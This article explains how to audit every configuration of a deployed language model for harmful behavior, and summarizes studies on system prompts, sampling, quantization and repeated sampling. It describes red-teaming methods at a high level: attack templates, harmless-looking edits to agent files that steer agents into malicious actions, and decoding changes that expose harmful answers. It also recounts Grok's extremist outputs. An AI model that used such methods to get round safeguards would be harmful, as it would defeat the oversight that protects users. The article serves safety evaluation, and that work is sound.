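# Auditing every configuration of a deployed AI model for harmful behavior

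## What is a model's configuration space, and what would an audit of it establish?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Companies that develop these models rent them out with many settings. A business that rents one writes standing instructions for it, decides which software tools it can use and picks how long it reasons before answering. Some developers also publish the model as files that anyone can download and alter. A *configuration* is one complete combination of these choices, and a person's *configuration space* is the set of configurations that person can choose.

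Before release, developers test their models for harmful behavior, such as helping with weapons or fraud, or taking destructive actions that nobody asked for. They usually test in a few configurations, often only the *default configuration*, which applies when nobody changes anything. Customers then run the model in many others. An audit of the configuration space is meant to determine how harmful the model's behavior could be in the worst of those, and whether the developer can put an upper bound on that harm.

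### How a model comes to refuse

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until an end marker or a length limit stops the process. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, multiply the steps to get the probability of a whole answer y₁…yₙ to a prompt x:

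P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

So a model has a whole distribution over answers to each prompt, and the user sees a single draw from it.

A network's *weights* are the numbers that determine these probabilities. A developer first sets them by training the model on a huge body of text, some of it about poisons and burglary. At that stage the model will continue a harmful request about as readily as any other. In safety training, which comes next, the developer either shows the model harmful requests with refusals as the desired answers, or scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods move probability from harmful answers to refusals. It seldom all moves, and Nazeri and colleagues expect harmful answers to keep a small probability even in well-trained models. *Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished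 model further on new examples, changes the same weights as safety training, so it can also move the probability back.

Some of a model's refusals are meant to be adjustable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor business customers can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Auditors look for configurations that break hard rules, such as a system prompt that gets the model to give bomb instructions. A system prompt that makes the model rude is working as designed, because it only changes a default.

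A finished product includes other software around the model. OpenAI lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. Anthropic runs separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity around one of its Claude models, according to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and a request that trips a classifier returns a refusal labelled with the policy area. The word *safeguard* covers both protections trained into the model and protections added around it.

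### The settings, in order of access

The table goes from what any user can change to what only someone with the model's weights can change. "Developer" here means the company that trained the model.

| Setting | Who controls it | Can the developer see its use, and revoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| User input: the messages, in any language | Anyone with an account | Sees it on its own servers; can ban the account |
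| System prompt: standing instructions ahead of the conversation | The business that deploys the model; in personal agents, the user | Sees it with each request; can cut off the customer |
| Sampling parameters (temperature, top-p, top-k): rules for drawing the next token | Whoever writes the request to the API, the developer's programming interface | Sees them; can stop accepting them |
| Prefill: a start to the model's answer that the caller writes | Same | Sees it; can stop accepting it |
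| Reasoning effort: how much the model works through before it answers | Same | Sees it; can fix or limit the level |
| Tools, and the scaffold (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) | The customer, within what the API allows | Sees tool calls and returned results, but not everything the customer's software does; can withdraw its own tools |
| Fine-tuning API: customers send examples, the developer trains and keeps the weights | The customer | Sees the examples; can refuse the job or withdraw the tuned model |
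| Numerical precision: how many bits store each weight | Whoever runs the hardware | Only on its own servers |
| Full weights | Anyone who has the files | Neither |

Control over the upper rows has become fairly fine-grained. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that since October 2026 a platform can tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can ban one customer instead of the whole platform. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 only with 30-day data retention unless it expressly authorizes otherwise.

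Developers have also started to remove settings. Anthropic warns that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k, or contains a prefill. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature and top-p from any request whose reasoning effort is above "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so customers can't set the temperature on either model. Defaults also change, so switching models can alter a setting the customer never chose. A request that left out the effort level ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5, but the same request runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5.

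The line between user and business is less firm than the table suggests. In OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, the system prompt is made up of files that describe the agent's personality, its user, its periodic tasks and its memory. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) point out in *CONTRA* that such an agent also keeps notes on past interactions, which feed back into its context. Part of the configuration therefore accumulates without anyone choosing it. Anthropic also offers a beta feature that allows the set of tools to change during a conversation.

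Some safeguards are settings that customers can change. Google's Gemini API has five adjustable filters (harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content, jailbreaks) with four thresholds each, which makes 1,024 combinations. Google's *Safety settings* lists the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models as "Off". Customers can't modify or disable a separate layer that covers severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

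Precision is the setting most likely to go unnoticed. Operators often compress weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4, a step known as quantization, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two models through a hosting company, left top-p and top-k at the host's defaults, and did not record the quantization or the hardware, so the study's records don't fully identify the configuration tested. Developers can see even less when a model runs on the user's own device. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of one such model, documents failures that reach users without passing through server-side moderation.

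Nothing in the right-hand column still holds for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI can't do this for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from a single site, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also switch off any filter that ships with the weights.

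### The audit question

Fix a configuration c and an input x. The model now has a definite distribution over answers, and a judge (a person, a classifier, another language model) can mark each possible answer as harmful or harmless. Let p(c, x) be the total probability of the answers marked harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, call this the harmful reachability of a prompt, and they also take its maximum over the prompts that an attacker tries. An audit takes the maximum over configurations as well:

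W(C) = the largest value of p(c, x), over every configuration c in C and every input x

Here C is the configuration space of whichever person the auditors are worried about. Every mistake the judge makes carries over into the number. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of forbidden terms as the judge, which can't distinguish a warning that mentions a term from an instruction that uses it.

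Suppose a tester finds one configuration and one input for which the model answers harmfully about 30% of the time. Then W(C) is at least about 0.3. More searching can raise that figure but never lower it, which is why Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, hold that the worst behavior found in an evaluation gives only a *lower bound* on the worst case. A safety claim needs an *upper bound*, such as "No permitted configuration yields a harmful answer more than once in a million draws." That claim covers every pair of c and x, including all the pairs nobody tried. Testing every pair is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just 20 tokens.

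Configurations have no order that would let a tester extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones, as an engineer can infer that a bridge that has held 50 tonnes will hold 40. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), after compression to 4 bits, one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, refused more harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, while another, Qwen3-4B, refused fewer of the same prompts. A tester also can't assume that English is safer than other languages, since English came out worst for 36.1% of the model configurations in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). Sampling statistics can give an upper bound, at a stated confidence, on the probability of harmful behavior for one fixed prompt in one fixed configuration, but it is hard to extend that bound to all prompts and configurations.

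The question also needs a probability threshold. A behavior is reachable when some available configuration and input produce it with more than a stated probability. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, the network gives every token a probability above zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string is possible. Without a threshold, every behavior would count as reachable for any such model, and the audit would have nothing to determine.

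Where to put the threshold depends on how many attempts users will make in total. Nazeri and colleagues computed guaranteed minimum probabilities of harmful output at temperature 1. For one model and prompt, the minimum was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which by itself would mean one harmful answer in some 44 trillion draws. For another pair, it was about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 2.4 million, and a popular service can produce that many answers in a short time. A single user can also get a harmful answer by trying repeatedly. The chance of at least one in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a user needs about 350 tries for even odds at p = 0.002, but only three at p = 0.211.

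Those last two values come from real models. Kapoor and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models and always took the most probable next token. All four had an *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer) of 0%. The probability of harmful continuations was nonetheless 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are rough because the method follows at most 256 openings of eight tokens each and relies on another language model to judge harm. They still tracked observed harm fairly well. When the team sampled 100 full answers per prompt and judged them with a separate classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and observed harm was 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model.

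### Average harm, worst permitted harm, harm after modification

"Is this model safe?" can mean any of three questions, and people often present a reassuring answer to one as if it answered another.

Auditors may want to know how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. This is the average of p(c, x), weighted by how often each configuration and input occur. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated it by taking real past conversations and having an unreleased model write the next reply. Their work drew on about 1.3 million conversations. On the kinds of prohibited content where a comparison was possible, when the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. In one case it badly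 underestimated a kind of cheating, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. The more important limit for an audit of configurations is that the main experiments left out API traffic, where customers write their own system prompts and choose their own settings. Williams and colleagues also treat stress-testing for rare cases as a separate task.

A model can have a low average rate of harmful output and still produce it often in one configuration. If one conversation in 10,000 takes place in a configuration where the model gives harmful output half the time, this adds only 5 cases per 100,000 conversations to the overall rate. That is small enough to pass as noise, but anyone who finds the configuration can get harmful output on about half of their attempts.

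Nöther and colleagues tested whether such a configuration exists within the permitted space. They started from a fresh OpenClaw installation and took 473 popular skills, which are installable files that tell an agent how to use an outside service. For each skill, a language model proposed two to five malicious actions, 1,590 in all. An automated search then edited the agent's files and ran each version with simulated tools, trying up to 125 versions per action. Its instructions were to keep the edits harmless-looking and never to request the action. The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, after changing 2.5 files on average, and for at least one action in 75.1% of the skills. A separate judge rated 8.2% of the successful configurations as malicious in themselves, so a small part of the result comes from edits that broke the rules of the search. Failing to find a configuration for the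 other 60.8% of actions in 125 attempts is not evidence that the agent is safe.

Ordinary behavior doesn't reliably rank models by their worst-case behavior. Kapoor and colleagues rewrote each request with 18 known attack templates, leaving the other settings alone, and kept the worst result. Mistral-7B, by far the leakiest model on plain requests, rose to 0.782, while the larger Qwen model went from 0.004 to 0.907. A tester who chose between the two by their plain-request scores would have picked the one that did worse under attack.

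The remaining question concerns the model after *tampering*, which means changing its weights or internal activations. C grows to include every modified version, so W(C) can only stay the same or rise. Che and colleagues consider the question relevant to models with open weights, models with a fine-tuning API, and models whose weights might leak. A developer that keeps its weights secure and sells no fine-tuning can reasonably concentrate on permitted configurations, but one that publishes its weights can't, because only the downloader's skill and budget then limit C.

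### An example with 9,600 configurations

A model with 8 types of system prompt, 4 temperatures, 5 sets of tools, 4 effort levels, 3 precisions and 5 languages would have 8 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 9,600 configurations. Language is a feature of the input, but it is included here because a tester has to choose it like any other setting.

This product is modest by current standards, but it already has too many configurations to test thoroughly. To check their estimates, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model, after cutting the number of harmful requests from 100 to 30 to save computation. Repeating this in all 9,600 configurations would take about 518 million answers. Benchmarks test very few configurations. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, uses one baseline configuration per model, in most cases at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.8 ran at its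 default temperature with adaptive thinking on, so comparing it with the others mixes the effect of the model with the effects of temperature and reasoning.

Restrictions like those OpenAI has adopted shrink the space considerably. If one of the four effort levels is "none", and temperature is adjustable only at that level, the 16 pairs of temperature and effort become 7 and the total drops to 4,200. A customer of a hosted service normally can't choose the precision either, which leaves that customer 1,400 configurations, though the developer still has to know which precision its own servers use. None of these limits apply to someone who downloads the weights.

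These counts include each type of system prompt only once, however it is worded. With ten wordings of each type, 9,600 configurations become 96,000, and a fine-tuning API adds a new model for every set of examples a customer might send. Testers who can do only a few dozen runs sometimes use a *covering array*, a small set of configurations in which every combination of values for any two settings (or three, or more) appears at least once.

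## How far do system prompts change what a model will do?

A chatbot receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, so the probability of each token in its answer depends on both. Businesses use the system prompt to name the assistant, describe its tools, set the format of its answers and list topics it should avoid. Developers train their models to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it, which makes it one of the strongest settings a business controls.

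A 40-sentence prompt with two possible wordings for each sentence has about 1.1 trillion versions, all with roughly the same meaning. Testers can't try them all, so they have to group prompts by purpose and test a few wordings from each group, assuming that prompts with the same purpose have similar effects. A theorem on adversarial prompts, covered later with the other proofs, is relevant to how risky that assumption is.

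### Refusing more or judging better

Suppose a new system prompt raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 90% to 97.7%. The model may have become better at recognizing harm, or it may just refuse more of everything. A test made up only of harmful requests can't distinguish these. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study memory and perception, separates them with two numbers:

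d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. *Discriminability*, d′, is higher when refusals separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly. The *response criterion*, c, measures overall willingness to refuse, and a lower c means more refusals. Here is the arithmetic for an invented model under three prompts:

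| | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Prompt that only makes it refuse more | 97.7% | 28.7% | 2.56 | −0.72 |
| Prompt that makes it judge better | 97.7% | 2.3% | 3.99 | 0 |

The model would get the same score on a benchmark of harmful requests with either new prompt, but one prompt makes it refuse to help more than a quarter of its legitimate users.

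Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured response bias and discriminability in 13 models. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt names the priority, an explicit one adds conditions for applying it, and the clearest also gives a default for uncertain cases. They wrote three wordings for each combination, for a total of 72 prompts. They tested ten open-weight models on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt.

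The prompts mostly changed the models' willingness to refuse, measured by c (a lower c means a model is readier to refuse). Discriminability, measured by d′, depended far more on the model than on the prompt. After allowing for the other factors, the prompt family accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in c and 8.0% in d′. Clarity accounted for 18.8% in c and 1.4% in d′, and its effect on d′ was not statistically significant. All 13 models were readier to refuse under the refusal prompts (average c of 0.302) than under the direct-answer prompts (0.553).

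At the study's average d′ of about 2.4, that difference in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from roughly 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. So the effect is consistent but not enormous. The remaining 19% to 26% of responses to harmful requests are not all harmful, because the analysis counts clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals. The share of clarifying questions also varied with the prompt, from 47.4% of responses under the clarification prompts to 32.3% under the others.

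The evidence is thinner for the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each faced only 28 to 30 requests in the refusal analysis. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the responses. One human rater agreed with its final labels on 72 of 105 responses, though they agreed on 18 of the 21 the human called refusals. The main pattern held when Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

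For an audit of the worst case, the choice of prompts matters more than these measurement problems. All 72 prompts state reasonable priorities, and the analysis pools the three wordings in each condition, so a single bad wording would barely affect the results. The study measures how much ordinary prompts change a model's behavior. Nöther and colleagues' automated search for harmless-looking files that led an agent to act maliciously comes closer to testing the worst case. Gupta and Tanwisuth also leave open whether their pattern holds for agents. A study of tool calls, discussed in the section on tools and scaffolds, varied system prompts for agents.

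### An email agent under different instructions

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports much larger swings. Models read an email and decided, with no human check, whether to follow its link or block it. Litvak built 1,000 phishing emails around real malicious links, added 1,000 legitimate emails, and tested 11 models under 10 prompting strategies, for 220,000 decisions at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails with a security-first prompt and 97% with a prompt that stressed efficiency. Businesses could ordinarily write an efficiency prompt for an executive's assistant, so nobody would have to attack the system to put it in the bad configuration.

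Averaged over the models, the security-first prompt let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. The efficiency prompt let through 55% of phishing emails and blocked 26% of legitimate ones. Much of this difference is again a change in how readily the models block email, but d′, which measures how well they distinguish phishing from legitimate email, also fell from roughly 1.3 with the security-first prompt to 0.5 with the efficiency prompt.

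These strategies varied the system prompt and the instruction accompanying each email together. To separate their effects, Litvak ran a *factorial* experiment on two Gemini models, testing every combination of a neutral or security-oriented system prompt with a neutral or security-oriented user prompt. The table shows the share of phishing emails that each model caught.

| Model | Both prompts neutral | Only the user prompt security-oriented | Only the system prompt security-oriented | Both security-oriented |
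|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

Averaged over both user prompts, the security-oriented system prompt raised detection by 32.0 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash and 37.4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Switching the user prompt, averaged over both system prompts, changed detection by only 0.9 and 10.6 points, respectively.

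The effect of the user prompt depended on the system prompt. On Gemini 3 Flash, the security-oriented user prompt raised detection by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points under the security-oriented one, which averages to only 0.9 points. The difference between the two changes, called the *interaction*, was −27.4 points on Gemini 3 Flash and −30.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

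Part of that interaction is unavoidable because detection can't exceed 100%, and adding the two separate gains on Gemini 3 Flash to the neutral baseline would predict 113.1%. But that limit doesn't explain why detection fell when Litvak combined two instructions that each helped alone. A tester who varied one setting at a time from the default would have expected the combination to be the safest of the four, but it wasn't on either model. The factorial results also cover only phishing emails, so they don't measure how many legitimate emails each combination blocked.

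Litvak's later prompts are a partial exception to Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding. One told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of phishing emails while blocking 3.8% of legitimate ones, compared with about 83% under the security-first prompt. Greater willingness to approve emails alone couldn't have produced this result. The prompt directed the model to specific, informative evidence, whereas Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts set general priorities.

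The gain depended on the test set, though. The two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails in which they didn't, as when a colleague shares a document hosted elsewhere, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72%. It also caught only 30.1% of 73 phishing emails whose senders controlled a matching domain, which costs about $10 a year. A further prompt that allowed the model to block suspicious emails despite a match recovered much of the loss, but its side effects varied by model. It raised the share of legitimate emails blocked by 2.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 65.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. An auditor can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will have a similar effect on another.

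### What deployed prompts contain

The prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment run from a few words to a few sentences. Commercial prompts are far longer and devote little text to safety. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, nearly all of them leaked or reconstructed. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Across the whole collection, about 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, 12% with formatting and style, and 5% with safety policy. Lines with emphatic markers such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL" covered tool procedures about 11 times as often as harmful content.

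Many prompts also contain instructions that can conflict. In 286 of them, some language calls for brevity and some for thoroughness, and 15 combine safety rules with language about unrestricted content. Patsakis and colleagues caution that such pairs don't necessarily contradict each other in context. Still, these prompts are very different from the configuration tested by a benchmark that adds one clear safety sentence to an otherwise empty prompt.

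Leaked prompts are weak evidence about any particular product. They may be incomplete, altered or out of date, and 341 of the 407 files had no near-duplicate in the other three collections to corroborate them. The classifier that sorted the text was right on 35 of 48 sampled passages. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts, which allowed a partial check on five Claude models. For four of them, the leaked version contained 76% to 94% of the official text word for word, measured in five-word runs. For the fifth, it contained only 38%.

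The leaked prompts in these pairs averaged 20,215 words, and the official ones averaged 3,080. Safety policy took up a smaller share of the leaked text (8.9%, against 34.5% of the official text) but more words (roughly 1,800, against 1,100). The leaked prompts also contained a great deal of material about tools. If the leaks are accurate, a tester who used only the published prompt would leave out most of what the model receives.

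Word counts are also a poor measure of influence. Patsakis and colleagues did not test behavior, and they point out that a single sentence can be decisive.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on X. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt for these replies without authorization. xAI said in a statement, reprinted by VentureBeat, that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. The statement does not include the wording of the change.

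Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) describes replies that raised the subject in conversations about video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, received one after she posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

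The July incident was worse. According to xAI, an update to code that feeds into Grok restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that when a user asked which historical figure could best "deal with" Jewish people, Grok named Hitler.

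xAI then ran *ablations*, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones cause a behavior. It blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another had it match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the last called for engaging, humanlike replies. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused. The company published no rates from these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

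Press reports at the time, including NPR's, attributed the behavior to a different line, which told the model not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added that line the weekend before and removed it on July 8. The prompts xAI published included it, but the programmer Simon Willison looked through their history and found that the line about not being afraid to offend was missing. An outside auditor who relied on the published prompts that week would therefore have tested the wrong configuration.

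There is also a reasonable objection to blaming the prompt. Willison (2025) quotes Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so the fault lay at least partly in how xAI had trained Grok. Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, 2025). The New York Times tested Grok and found that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, according to The Decoder's summary.

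The objection is probably right about responsibility, but it doesn't justify evaluating the model apart from its prompt. If prompts easily change the behavior of some models but not others, a test under one prompt can't show which kind a developer has. The result applies only to that model with that prompt, and a change to either calls for a new test. In both incidents the edit came from inside xAI, so limits on what customers may write would not have prevented it.

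xAI has since reported tests of this kind. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says the model refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt included the refusal policy, so a score obtained with the policy doesn't apply to a deployment that leaves it out. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) there is a test with an attack in the system prompt, and the rate of harmful answers was 0.00. Rounding to two decimals could hide a rate of nearly 1 in 200, and the figure covers only the attacks that xAI tried. It's also doubtful that such a test would have caught the July failure, because the lines xAI blamed concerned tone and engagement and contained no harmful request.

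## Do sampling settings and compression change whether a model refuses?

Sampling settings and compression can both change whether a model refuses, even though neither looks like a safety decision. Operators adjust sampling to get more or less varied text, and they compress a model to save memory. A system prompt changes the scores that a network computes for possible next tokens. Compression also changes these scores slightly on every prompt, because it rounds the network's weights. Sampling settings change only how software picks a token from the scores.

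### How temperature, top-k and top-p work

The network's score for a token is its *logit*. Software divides each logit z by the temperature T, takes the exponential, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model has only two options, refusing and complying, and refusing leads by 5 logits. At temperature T, the probability of compliance is 1 / (1 + e^(5/T)), which is 0.67% when T is 1. At temperature 0.5, the lead is effectively 10 logits, and compliance drops to 0.005%. At temperature 2, the lead is effectively 2.5 logits, and compliance rises to 7.6%, roughly 1,700 times the figure at 0.5. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called *greedy decoding*.

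Lowering the temperature can make a model less likely to refuse, because it favors whichever option is already more likely. If complying leads refusing by 1 logit, the probability of complying is 62% at temperature 2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 0.5. *Q-resafe* (2025) includes a case where a model refused at the default temperature of 0.9 but gave a harmful answer at 0.7, though a single answer at each setting could also differ by chance.

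The opening of an answer does much to determine whether the model refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that internal features associated with refusal in Qwen2.5-7B were active less often in the first few tokens at temperature 2 than at temperature 1. High temperature is mainly a concern for prompts the model would normally refuse. On prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.72% to 1.40% of its answers at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model.

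Top-k and top-p discard unlikely tokens before one is drawn. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the two-option example at temperature 1, refusing has a probability of 99.3%, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps only that option and the model can't comply. A top-k of 2 keeps both options. At temperature 2, the probability of refusing falls to 92.4%, below 0.95, so top-p also keeps both options and the model complies 7.6% of the time (assuming the software applies temperature first). A tester who tried a top-p of 0.95 only at temperature 1 would never see the model comply.

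Without truncation, every text has some probability, because an exponential is never zero. Truncation makes a text impossible if any of its tokens falls outside the set permitted at that step. This guarantee covers only that exact text. Another text with the same harmful content may use permitted tokens throughout, and even a top-k of 10 leaves 10²⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens, too many to check.

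### Top-k and top-p on the same model

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) define the jailbreak oracle problem as determining whether a given model, prompt and decoding rule can produce a harmful answer whose likelihood exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at one ten-thousandth of the likelihood of a typical answer of the same length. They searched for such answers to 128 harmful prompts, for up to ten minutes per prompt.

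Researchers found a harmful answer for 24.2% of the prompts at the default settings of Llama 3.1 8B (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9), and for more than 90% with top-k, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. When the model is confident in a refusal, top-p leaves it little to choose from except refusal tokens, while top-k always leaves k tokens, however unlikely most of them are. The default settings left an average of only about 2.3 tokens at each step.

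These percentages count prompts for which a sufficiently likely harmful answer exists. They don't measure how often an ordinary user would get one, so the fourfold increase doesn't mean that harmful output became four times as common. The lower figure could also be too low, because at the default settings the search ran out of time on 69.5% of prompts. It covered every possibility and found nothing for only about 8 of the 128 prompts.

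For 30 prompts, Lin and colleagues found a harmful answer only when they changed the decoding from its default settings. They suspect that safety training overfits to the defaults, which is plausible because developers probably train and test at the same settings. But many searches timed out, so some of the 30 prompts may just have been harder to search at the default. One model mostly avoided this weakness after latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations while teaching it to behave safely. Its discovery rate was 0% at the default and 2.3% with a top-k of 5.

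Lin and colleagues compared decoding rules on only the one 8-billion-weight model. They also tested seven others, with up to 72 billion weights, at default settings, and the rates ranged from 7.0% for Llama 2 to 95.3% for Vicuna, an early open chat model.

### Asking again

If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the tries are independent, a user has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. The tries are independent when the user sends the same request each time and the software makes a fresh random draw. The chance is much lower if the provider suspends the account after the tenth attempt.

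This formula applies to the rate of harmful answers for a single request, not to an average over many requests. A model with a 1% average might answer every request harmfully 1% of the time, in which case 100 tries per request would produce at least one harmful answer for about 63% of requests. Or it might always give harmful answers to the same 1% of requests and never to the others, in which case more tries wouldn't raise that percentage. A benchmark that takes one answer per request can't distinguish these two cases.

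In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open-weight models. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 and compared the results with a single greedy answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
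| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Most of these models, then, have a small probability of answering each of many requests harmfully. The ranking of the models also depends on how many answers are sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but more after about 1,000 answers per request.

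With samples this large, the judge's mistakes also add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if none did. The Olmo result implies that, if errors fell evenly across requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, so error alone probably doesn't explain Llama's 74%. Errors could still inflate that figure if the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals more often than Olmo's. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8, and the measured success rate was 50%, 80% or 100% depending on the judge. The 100% came from a keyword test, which can count an incoherent answer as a success because it contains no refusal.

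### Steady averages, unstable decisions

Most safety benchmarks use one answer per prompt. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how reliable that answer is, using 876 harmful prompts and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the software's random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled the 70,080 answers as refusing, partly complying or complying.

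For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 answers. Many of those changes were between a refusal and a partial, hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the average share of unstable prompts across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when he counted them as refusals it fell to 11.4%. Much of the instability also came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, where an inconsistent refusal is less serious than it would be for weapons. Of the 112 prompts that a keyword search put in the copyright group, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 about self-harm.

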